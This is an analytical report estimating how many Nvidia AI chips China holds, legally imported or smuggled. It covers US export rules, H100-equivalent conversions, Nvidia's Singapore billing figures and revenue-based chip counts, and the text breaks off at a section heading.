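# Estimating how many Nvidia AI chips China holds, legal and smuggled

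## What is being counted: the chips, the export rules and the unit

Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of AI chips, also called AI accelerators, which are processors for training and running AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has limited which AI chips Nvidia may sell to China, and it has changed the limits several times. Chinese companies bought large numbers of the chips that stayed legal, and smugglers brought in others. Neither government publishes a count, and Nvidia doesn't either, so researchers estimate China's holdings from company accounts, customs records, court files, black-market prices and statistical models. Holdings are the chips physically in mainland China on a given date, however they got there.

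The export controls are meant to keep Chinese developers short of computing power, and nobody can tell whether they work without knowing how much has reached China anyway. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that without a credible number, judging the controls and the size of the American lead is guesswork. The lead depends heavily on how many chips reach China. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank paper, estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China, but only if no American AI chips reached China by sale or smuggling.

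The count also tests whether outsiders can measure a country's AI chips without its help, which any agreement to limit computing power would require if one side refused inspectors. So far the precision is poor. ChinaTalk is confident that its total is right to within a factor of ten, but not much more precisely than that.

### The export rules in order

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first broad rule restricting AI chip exports to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. These included the A100, on sale since 2020, and its successor, the H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 and slowed only the links between chips. These were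 the first export-compliant chips, meaning chips that Nvidia weakened to fall below the US limits then in force.

Fast chips with slower links stayed exempt from the first rule for a year. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended that exemption with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS had planned for the change to take effect after 30 days, but according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*, the government told Nvidia within a week that the rule applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100 and H800.

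Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth. Nvidia could sell it freely until April 9, 2025, when the US government told the company that exports to China now needed a license. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter before the requirement and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. In July the US government promised to grant licenses, and it issued the first in August. Sales under these licenses brought Nvidia only about $60 million, because the Chinese government had discouraged buyers by publicly questioning whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. By December, as IFP noted, Chinese regulators had banned imports of the chip.

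That same month President Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip that Nvidia had not weakened for China. The formal rule, in the Federal Register (2026) of January 15, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, exceed both limits. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product, and a laboratory in the United States must test samples of each batch. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they have to enter the United States for the test, and a 25% tariff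 applies when they do.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing then held back most of the imports. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the approved chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, gives sales of $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) adds that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter excludes data-center revenue from China.

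The latest BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. If the final user or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States, the exporter only has to report the sale. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's reason, a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Diversion is when a chip leaves its declared buyer or destination for China.

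The other part deals with remote access, the use by Chinese companies of chips in data centers outside China. An exporter needs a license to ship chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or about 300 B200s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Those that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centers to avoid the limits on physical shipments. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads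 to Asia* (2026), gives a less flattering account, describing the Commerce Department as "scrambling" after press accounts that it had ignored smuggling. The rule is too recent to have affected any estimate of holdings made so far.

### The chips

The table gives Nvidia's published speeds and bandwidths, rounded, for the fastest version of each chip. The third column is the unit most estimates use.

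| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 0.32 | 2.0 | Legal until the 2022 controls |
| A800 | 624 | 0.32 | 2.0 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 3.35 | Barred since the 2022 controls |
| H800 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 3.35 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 4.0 | Legal until April 2025; by license since |
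| H200 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 4.8 | Barred until January 2026; by license since |
| B200 | about 5,000 | about 2.5 | 8.0 | Barred throughout |
| B300 | about 5,000 | about 2.5 | 8.0 | Barred throughout |

A smuggled chip is one that reached China in breach of US export controls, so its status depends on when it crossed the border. An A100 in a Chinese server room may have been imported legally, since Nvidia was allowed to sell A100s to China for two years. An H100 or a B200 on the mainland almost certainly came in illegally. So did any H200 that arrived in 2025, but one that arrived in September 2026 may have come with a license. Researchers who count smuggled chips from photographs or dealers' offers now need to know when each H200 came in.

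### The H100-equivalent

Because the chips differ so much in strength, most researchers convert them to a common unit before adding them up. A chip's value in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one H100. The research group Epoch AI uses this definition in its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, and ChinaTalk follows it. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e (296 ÷ 1,979), an A800 as 0.32 (624 ÷ 1,979) and an H800 as 1. A company with 100,000 of each therefore has 300,000 chips but about 147,000 H100e.

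Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because developers now use it widely for running models, and the major laboratories also use it for training. In most cases another format would give nearly the same ratios between chips, since halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed. Blackwell chips such as the B300 are an exception because they can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips (such as the H100, H200 and H20) cannot. A B300 is three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, so if Chinese companies learn to use 4-bit numbers, each smuggled B300 will be worth more than 2.5 H100s.

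A much larger distortion affects the H20. Training a model involves processing large batches of text at once, so the chip uses each of the model's parameters many times after fetching it from memory, and training speed depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic. A finished model writes its answer one word-fragment at a time. For each fragment, the chip has to read the parameters again and does little arithmetic with each, so writing speed depends mostly on how fast the memory delivers them. On that measure the H20, at 4.0 terabytes per second, is worth about 1.2 H100s. The official conversion counts it as 0.15 H100s, an eighth as much.

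Real workloads fall between the two figures, because reading a long prompt or serving many users in one batch takes more arithmetic per byte. Still, ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving models. By ChinaTalk's unit figures, H20s make up 77% of the Nvidia chips sold legally to China. Their share is 51% when the chips are counted in H100e and 85% when they are weighted by memory bandwidth. An estimate in H100e is therefore a fair guide to how much training Chinese companies could do, but it seriously underestimates how many users they could serve.

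These figures all come from specification sheets, so they don't account for software, breakdowns, or the fact that Nvidia does not repair smuggled machines.

### Bought, held, owned abroad, rented abroad

Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from counting different things. A Chinese company may have bought a chip that is not yet in China. It may also own chips in a data center abroad, or rent time on chips that a foreign company owns there. Only chips on the mainland count as China's holdings.

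The number of H200s in China depends heavily on whether Hong Kong is included. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, puts about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong in early November and adds that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips there count as having arrived, even though they have not entered the mainland. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion of the latest quarter had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's selling price. Some may date from an earlier quarter, but the gap is wide enough to treat the figure with caution. The same report mentions small quantities that moved by indirect routes. Moving a licensed H200 from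 Hong Kong to Shenzhen without Beijing's approval breaks Chinese import rules, but these estimates count the chip as smuggled only if the move also violates its American license.

Orders are an even less direct measure of holdings. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s. Nvidia is allowed to export these graphics cards, which are weaker than its data-center chips, and most counts of AI accelerators would leave them out even after delivery.

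Chinese policy, like American policy, can lead Chinese companies to own chips abroad. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each approved company could buy up to about 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. But US rules also discourage ownership abroad. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to ship restricted chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going, and the Federal Register text of January 2026 kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad. Until this November, renting was easier because a Chinese company using machines owned by an American or Malaysian company exported nothing. ChinaTalk's largest example is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle, an American cloud company, runs and ByteDance uses.

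Remote access is better left out of holdings because it can end. A new rule or a lapsed contract could cut off a Chinese company renting chips in Johor, but would not remove chips already in a Beijing data center. ChinaTalk also doubts that remote chips are much use for large-scale training, because of the signal delay between China and the data center. This objection looks weak, since the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same building, and The Straits Times describes Chinese companies using data centers in Malaysia and Thailand for such training.

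Headline totals often combine these categories. ChinaTalk's best-known figure, 2.8 million H100e, covers all the computing power that China can use. More than two thirds of it is Chinese-made chips and remote access, which leaves roughly 900,000 H100e of foreign chips inside the country, a few of them from AMD. A running total of sales also differs slightly from the stock of working chips. Epoch AI counts chips once they are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on, and like ChinaTalk it doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. Epoch AI thinks leaving these in has little effect, since most of the world's AI chips are only a few years old. The effect is probably larger for China, where the A100s and A800s date from 2023 or before.

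### What a 90% interval means

Most of the estimates come with a range. ChinaTalk estimates 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This means the estimator thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value is within the interval, usually with a 5% chance that it is above and a 5% chance that it is below. The interval is based on judgment about the inputs, whereas the margin of error in an opinion poll is based on a random sample. If the estimator has missed a whole smuggling route, the true value could be well outside the interval. The upper end is usually further from the central estimate than the lower end, because the true count could be three times the estimate but can't be below zero. Epoch AI's sales figures typically have an interval of about a factor of 1.5 in each direction.

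ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million. After rounding, those limits equal the sums of the low ends and the high ends of its ranges for legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and remote access. The true total would reach either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the 90% interval for the total is narrower than the published one.

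## Nvidia's revenue by region and the Singapore billing puzzle

Nvidia must publish its revenue by region, so its accounts are an obvious place to start counting China's chips. From 2023 on, many readers noticed how much of that revenue came from Singapore, a city with few new data centers, and suspected that the real buyers were Chinese. They were partly right, but the regional revenue figures weren't enough to prove it or to estimate how many chips were smuggled.

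### Three ways to place a sale on a map

Suppose the Singapore office of a Californian cloud company orders servers for a data center in Malaysia. A revenue table would list the sale under Singapore if it used billing location (where Nvidia sends the invoice), under Malaysia if it used shipping destination, and under the United States if it used the customer's headquarters. None of these tables would show who uses the chips or where they are a year later.

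Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024. The company sorted its revenue by customers' billing location in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and the first two quarters of fiscal 2026, then switched to the location of customers' headquarters. *Segment Information*, the regional note in its fiscal 2026 annual report, explains that headquarters provide "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue" and recalculates fiscal 2024 and 2025 on the new basis.

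Neither basis shows where the goods went, but Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, reports its revenue by shipping destination. Thailand accounted for 10.9% of that revenue in the year to June 2025, according to *Note 15. Segment Reporting* (2025). In each of the previous two years, no country except the United States had reached 10%. A jump like that can help investigators decide where to look, though it doesn't show whether the servers stayed in Thailand.

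### What the switch did to Singapore and China

Fiscal 2025 is the best year for comparison because Nvidia has published that year's revenue both ways. Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes charts, gives the original figures by billing location. The last column shows the calculated difference between the two sets of figures.

| Fiscal 2025 revenue ($ billion) | By billing location | By headquarters | Difference |
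|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| Singapore and all other countries | 31.6 | 4.4 | −27.2 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 0 |

The original table listed Singapore separately, at $23.7 billion or 18% of revenue. The new table includes it in "Other," which totals only $4.4 billion for all countries outside the United States, China and Taiwan. At least $19.3 billion of the Singapore invoices must therefore have gone to companies from those three places. The new table also raises China's share from 13% to 19%, though the underlying sales are the same.

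The effect was larger in the quarter that ended in April 2025. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) reported revenue of $5.5 billion for China and $9.0 billion for Singapore. A year later, Nvidia restated the same quarter by customer headquarters, which raised China's figure by 75% to $9.7 billion. Joining the old series to the new one without accounting for this change would show a false jump in Chinese demand.

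The new China line doesn't measure AI chips in China either. Of the $9.7 billion, $4.6 billion was for H20s, which leaves about $5.1 billion for everything else. Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centers, including all its gaming cards and car electronics, was just under $5 billion that quarter. Even if Chinese companies had bought all of those products, they would still have bought some data-center equipment other than H20s, and they probably bought a good deal. Some of it may have been networking gear, and some may have gone into servers that a company such as Lenovo, headquartered in Hong Kong, sells around the world. Nvidia doesn't break down its regional revenue by product, so the filings don't show what this equipment was.

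In the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in China, although it had not yet earned anything from licensed H200 sales and Chinese regulators had banned the H20. Dividing that revenue by the price of an AI chip would add tens of thousands of accelerators to an estimate of China's holdings, even though legal imports that quarter were probably close to zero.

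### The argument that Singapore hid Chinese demand

In November 2023, weeks after the United States tightened its export controls, Nvidia reported $2.7 billion of quarterly revenue from Singapore. That was 15% of the total and five times as much as a year earlier. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, initially described the products as shipped to Singapore and calculated that the country had spent $600 per person on Nvidia chips, compared with $60 in the United States and about $3 in China.

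A former director of Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, suggested that the chips were for local data centers. Data Center Dynamics doubted this because existing data centers were already full and would need new power and cooling before they could take many AI servers. Singapore had just ended a three-year moratorium on new data centers and had allotted only 80 megawatts to four companies. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 80 megawatts can run about 57,000. At $30,000 each, the $2.7 billion billed to Singapore in a single quarter would buy 90,000.

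So most of the chips must have gone elsewhere. The publication quoted one commenter who suggested that Chinese companies were setting up shell companies in Singapore to get around the American rules. This was reasonable, since many Chinese technology companies have offices in Singapore and a foreign subsidiary is a convenient way to hide a buyer. Another commenter replied, as Nvidia later would, that the figure recorded where customers received their invoices, not where they used the chips.

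The argument resumed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model so capable that people asked which chips it had been trained on. By then Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, second only to the United States at 42%. TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) reports that American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter to the national security adviser, Mike Waltz. They wanted strict licensing for countries that would not curb shipments to China.

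### What Nvidia and Singapore answered

Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025 says that customers use Singapore to centralize their invoices and, according to Voronoi, that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of total revenue. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, said that products physically delivered to the country accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue and that the rest of the Singapore billing involved no local deliveries, TrendForce reported. The two figures are compatible. They imply that at least 89% of what Nvidia invoiced in Singapore went elsewhere by Nvidia's figure, and at least 94% by the minister's.

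From spring 2025, Nvidia also said that US-based customers had placed the orders behind more than 99% of the "controlled Data Center compute revenue" billed to Singapore. It repeated the claim for the July quarter, when Singapore again reached 22% of revenue, or around $10 billion. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Singapore Revenue Hits Record High, Now Second to the U.S*, took this as proof that no AI chips could be going from Singapore to China.

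That infers far too much from a footnote. "Controlled" refers to chips above the October 2023 limits, and Nvidia's examples include the A100, H100, H200 and B200 but not the H20. Chinese companies could have paid for any number of H20s through Singapore without changing the 99% figure. The statement also excludes gaming cards, whose makers have factories in the region, as Zuhair himself points out.

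The footnote also doesn't define "customer." Nvidia sells directly to server makers and distributors as well as to companies that run data centers. If an American server maker ordered the chips, Nvidia could truthfully call the customer US-based, regardless of who bought the finished servers. Later that February, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up.

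Still, the headquarters figures support Nvidia's main point. When Nvidia restated the April 2025 quarter, the US line rose by $4.9 billion, as expected if American companies had been paying for restricted chips through Singapore. The China line rose by $4.1 billion, so Chinese companies had been buying more than the old table showed, and some of the excess probably did go through Singapore. But Nvidia could move those sales to the China line only because it knew the buyers were Chinese. Sales to a smuggler's front company in Singapore or Malaysia would not have moved. The restatement therefore shows purchases by openly Chinese companies that the billing table had listed under other regions, but it gives almost no information about smuggling.

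### Testing both sides in chips

If every dollar Nvidia billed to Singapore bought AI chips for mainland China, the number of chips would depend on their price. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* describes a project in Malaysia with about 36,000 B200s and a cost of more than $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents (H100e), so this is about $28,000 per H100e.

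At that price, the $23.7 billion that Nvidia billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025 would have bought about 850,000 H100e. Nvidia was still selling mostly Hopper chips that year, but using $30,000 for an H100 gives a similar figure of 790,000. The Malaysian cost covers more than Nvidia's chips, so a dollar of Nvidia revenue should correspond to somewhat more computing power than this estimate assumes. But about 12% of Nvidia's revenue that year came from outside data centers, and removing that share from Singapore's total lowers the first figure to about 750,000.

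ChinaTalk's estimate allows for roughly 900,000 H100e of foreign chips in China, including everything Nvidia sold there legally over several years. If all the chips billed to Singapore had gone to China, a single year of invoices would nearly account for that total. Adding the next two quarters, with Singapore billings of $9.0 billion and around $10 billion, would bring the Singapore chips alone to 1.5 million H100e.

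ChinaTalk's figure is too rough to rule this out by itself. Nvidia's own recalculation is stronger evidence against it, because it raises the fiscal 2025 revenue attributed to China by only $7.9 billion and that attributed to the US by twice as much. If China's whole gain had come from Singapore and consisted of unrestricted-grade AI chips such as the H100, it would amount to about 280,000 H100e, a third of what the all-Singapore assumption requires. If the chips were H20s, the figure would be much smaller, because H20s provide far less processing power per dollar.

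Even the small shares of revenue given in the official replies could cover many smuggled chips. The 2% ceiling on Nvidia's $130.5 billion revenue is $2.6 billion, enough for about 93,000 H100e, and the minister's 1% would allow about 47,000. Both are upper limits on what could have been diverted to China, since the deliveries included other products and Singapore has data centers of its own. Still, 47,000 H100e is about a twentieth of all the foreign computing power that ChinaTalk estimates is in China, and it would fit within a share of revenue that Nvidia called "insignificant" in its filings.

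The 99% statement sets a tighter limit. Even if the full $9.0 billion billed to Singapore in the April 2025 quarter had been for controlled chips, less than $90 million could have come from customers based outside the United States, enough to buy about 3,200 H100e. If Nvidia classified its customers correctly, large-scale smuggling through Singapore invoices would have needed a US-based buyer somewhere in the chain.

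### Diversion from a third country

The shipping figures cover only Nvidia products that arrived in Singapore. They exclude servers that a smuggler orders through a Singapore company, has delivered to Malaysia, and then sends on to China. In fiscal 2025, at least $21 billion of goods that Nvidia billed to Singapore went to other countries, and Nvidia did not publish the destinations. If buyers had diverted 5% of those goods to China, it would have received around 38,000 H100e, and Nvidia's and the minister's statements would both still be true.

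Some restricted Nvidia chips certainly reach China through third countries. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces sanctions violations, identified 50 shipments that traders had moved through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight chips. At $28,000 per H100e, they contained fewer than 500 H100e in total. These shipments are little help in estimating how many chips reached China this way overall.

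Even a perfect record of first deliveries would miss chips that were later smuggled into China. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes a report by The Information that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips first installed in data centers in countries where Nvidia could sell them. According to the report, after the server suppliers had inspected the installations, workers dismantled the machines and sent them to China. The report relies on anonymous sources and doesn't give the number of chips.

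Legal arrangements can also hide who uses the chips. In the Malaysian project that Engadget describes, Singapore-based Aolani Cloud buys the equipment, and ByteDance uses the 36,000 chips for research and development outside China. Nvidia's headquarters table would place a direct sale to Aolani under "Other," and a shipping table would place it in Malaysia. Both would correctly exclude the chips from China's holdings, because ByteDance uses them remotely. But a researcher who sees only the revenue tables can't distinguish this project from one whose operator plans to send the servers to China.

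### Chinese owners with American addresses

Sorting revenue by customer headquarters was meant to show who was behind the invoices, but it does so only as far as Nvidia traces each customer's ownership. On November 25, 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers had Chinese owners.

RiCloud AI is a data-center company in San Jose whose parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later a preferred partner with priority access to the newest chips. CBS found that Nvidia's filings count sales to RiCloud as U.S. sales. The regional table can't confirm this because it doesn't name customers, but it is the expected result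 of classifying sales by the customer's own headquarters rather than its parent's.

Export law uses a broader test than Nvidia's regional revenue note, which mentions only headquarters. Nvidia said the April 2025 license requirement for the H20 covered companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. RiCloud can therefore be an American customer in Nvidia's accounts and a Chinese company under the export rules. A sale in San Jose is not an export, so the license question normally arises later, when someone wants to send the chips abroad.

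RiCloud's known business is large enough to matter but doesn't put any chips in China. Faisal writes that RiCloud agreed this year to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. With the usual eight chips per server, that is 2,400 B300s, or about 6,000 H100e. An unusual customer is a reason to ask who will use the servers and where, but it isn't evidence of smuggling. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) reports that the US government has not accused RiCloud or the other company of wrongdoing, and that companies in Southeast Asia bought or leased some of the chips.

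The other company, Aivres, is much bigger. According to Haslam (2026), *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, it is the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023, and it changed its name after the blacklisting. The blacklisting does not cover Aivres. Asia Times cites a New York Times investigation that found Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The investigation traced the servers to Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. At the Malaysian project's price, $3 billion would buy about 43,000 B200s, or 107,000 H100e.

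Those exports began while Nvidia was still reporting revenue by billing location, and they weaken the statement about US-based customers. Aivres has its offices in California, so if Nvidia classified customers by address, it could have counted any restricted chips that Aivres ordered through Singapore toward the 99%. Nobody has shown that Aivres paid through Singapore.

None of this would be visible in Nvidia's US revenue, which was $149.6 billion in fiscal 2026. A 1% error in that figure would hide $1.5 billion, or about 53,000 H100e. Taiwan's $42.3 billion is nearly as hard to interpret, because Taiwanese companies build servers for customers elsewhere. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. It doesn't say who received the other 24%, which could be worth up to $10 billion.

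In November 2026, the American press reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage, according to *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026) reports that Reuters could not find out which accounting issues the investigators were examining, so there is no reason yet to think that they include the regional figures. In any case, the revenue that Nvidia attributes to a named product, such as the $4.6 billion of H20s, is a better starting point for estimating China's chips than any line in the regional table.

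## Counting the chips Nvidia sold legally: A800, H800, H20 and H200

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI chips but seldom how many it sells. To estimate the number, a researcher has to work out how much of the revenue came from each model and what Nvidia charged for it. Epoch AI has done this for sales since the start of 2022, and in April 2026 ChinaTalk used the results to count the chips that Chinese buyers had obtained legally. The figures below are rounded.

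| Chip | Sold to China | H100-equivalents (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Total | 1,931,000 | 441,000 |

Chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, add 22,000 H100e. That brings ChinaTalk's total for legal imports to just over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. ChinaTalk is more confident in this number than in its figures for smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips or remote access. The H20 accounts for nearly half of the total, so the total depends heavily on the H20 count.

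### From revenue to chips

Nvidia splits its data-center revenue into networking (cables and switches) and compute (chips and servers). Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. A little of it comes from software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI counts 95% to 99% of it as hardware revenue.

The next step is to divide that revenue among the chips. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives often comment on the mix when they present quarterly results. They said, for instance, that Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of data-center compute revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025. Epoch AI uses such remarks and China's share of sales to estimate that the A800 and H800 together brought in about 20% of compute revenue while they were legal, and that the H20 brought in about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025.

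Dividing each chip's revenue by its price then gives the number sold. Nvidia rarely discloses prices, so Epoch AI collects them from news reports and analysts and sets a range for each chip. For the H800 it uses $25,000 to $35,000, which is the same as its 2023 range for the H100 except that the low end is slightly lower. Reuters had reported that a server with eight H800s sold for 2 million yuan, or about $280,000, close to the price of a similar H100 server. Some H800s reportedly resold for as much as $69,000, but Epoch AI regards that as unrepresentative. Nvidia's revenue also excludes dealers' markups, so dividing it by resale prices would undercount the chips sold.

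Complete servers cause the opposite problem. When Nvidia sells one, its compute revenue includes parts other than the AI chips, so dividing that revenue by the price of a bare chip gives too many chips. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than the chips inside it. The effect on Nvidia's revenue is much smaller, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. Epoch AI sets its price ranges wide enough to allow for this effect.

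Epoch AI accounts for uncertainty by running the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. For the H20 in fiscal 2025, one run might combine a 12% share of revenue with a price of $14,000 and give about 880,000 chips. Another might combine 14% with $11,000 and give 1.3 million. The median result becomes the estimate, and the spread of results gives the 90% interval. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) applies the same procedure to AMD, whose AI chip revenue is a guess in most quarters because AMD reports it together with revenue from ordinary server processors.

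The result counts sales, and Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers to a server maker, before the final customer has the chip. Epoch AI also assigns chips to China by where the buyer is based. Its *AI Chip Owners* says only that most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China. These figures exclude smuggled chips and Nvidia's unsold stock.

### The H20 by hand

Nvidia began shipping the H20 in February 2024, at the start of its fiscal 2025. ChinaTalk estimates H20 revenue by adding 13% of that year's compute revenue, or $13.3 billion, to the next quarter's $4.6 billion of H20 sales, for a total of $17.9 billion. At $12,000 per chip, that is 1.49 million H20s, or about 223,000 H100e at 0.15 H100e each. Epoch AI's central prices, $12,200 for 2024 and $11,400 for 2025, give a total within 2,000 chips of ChinaTalk's.

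The next table shows how the count changes if the average price was 20% lower or higher.

| Average price | H20s sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| $9,600 | 1.86 million | 279,000 |
| $12,000 | 1.49 million | 223,000 |
| $14,400 | 1.24 million | 186,000 |

A price 20% lower adds 25% to the count, while a price 20% higher removes only 17%, because the count is calculated by dividing by the price. China's legal total would rise by about 12% in the first case and fall by about 8% in the second.

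The error could be that large, but probably not much larger. Reuters reported prices of $12,000 to $15,000 in February 2024, and the trade site TechPowerUp reported $12,000 that July. Epoch AI's range for the year, $10,000 to $15,000, extends below both reports, which seems sensible if the reported prices include a distributor's margin. If Nvidia itself received $13,500 per chip, the middle of the Reuters range, it sold about 985,000 H20s in fiscal 2025, compared with 1.09 million at Epoch AI's central price.

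The revenue share is a bigger worry than the price. Nvidia published the $4.6 billion figure for the H20, but the other $13.3 billion, three quarters of the total, comes from the 13% estimate. Epoch AI supports that estimate by noting that China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. That share is by billing location and includes gaming cards and networking equipment. Using the 19% share by customer headquarters instead would give a total of about 2 million H20s.

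The April 2025 quarter shows why 13% is the better choice. Nvidia reported compute revenue of $34.2 billion, so H20s made up 13.5% of it, even though customers headquartered in China accounted for 22% of the company's total revenue. The quarter also allows a rough check on fiscal 2025. H20s made up 84% of Nvidia's China revenue by billing location and 47% by customer headquarters. If those proportions also held in fiscal 2025, H20 sales that year were $14.3 billion based on billing location or $11.9 billion based on headquarters. Epoch AI's figure of $13.3 billion lies between the two, and this range would put the total H20 count between 1.38 and 1.58 million. However, the H20 was new at the start of fiscal 2025, so its share may have been lower in the early months.

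### Why the A100 figure is the weakest

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so if Epoch AI estimates the revenue from one of these models correctly, it can assign nearly all of those chips to Chinese buyers. But Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so Epoch AI also has to estimate China's share of the sales. ChinaTalk calls this an imprecise science and says the A100 accounts for most of the uncertainty in its estimate of legal imports.

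The figure may also be too low, because it probably omits the A100s that China bought in 2020 and 2021. ChinaTalk describes the 198,000 A100s as China's purchases over the two years before the October 2022 controls, but Epoch AI's data begin in 2022, and the A100 had been shipping since June 2020. At $12,000 each, 198,000 A100s would have cost about $2.4 billion, or 21% of Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2023, which is a believable Chinese share for that year alone.

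The omission has a limited effect because an A100 has only a third of the arithmetic speed of an H100. If the true number were twice as high, China's legal total would rise to about 525,000 H100e, still within ChinaTalk's interval.

The price of an A100 is uncertain too. Single chips cost around $10,000 in 2023, but Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server had a list price of $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per chip, before any bulk discount.

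### Dividing revenue between the A800 and H800

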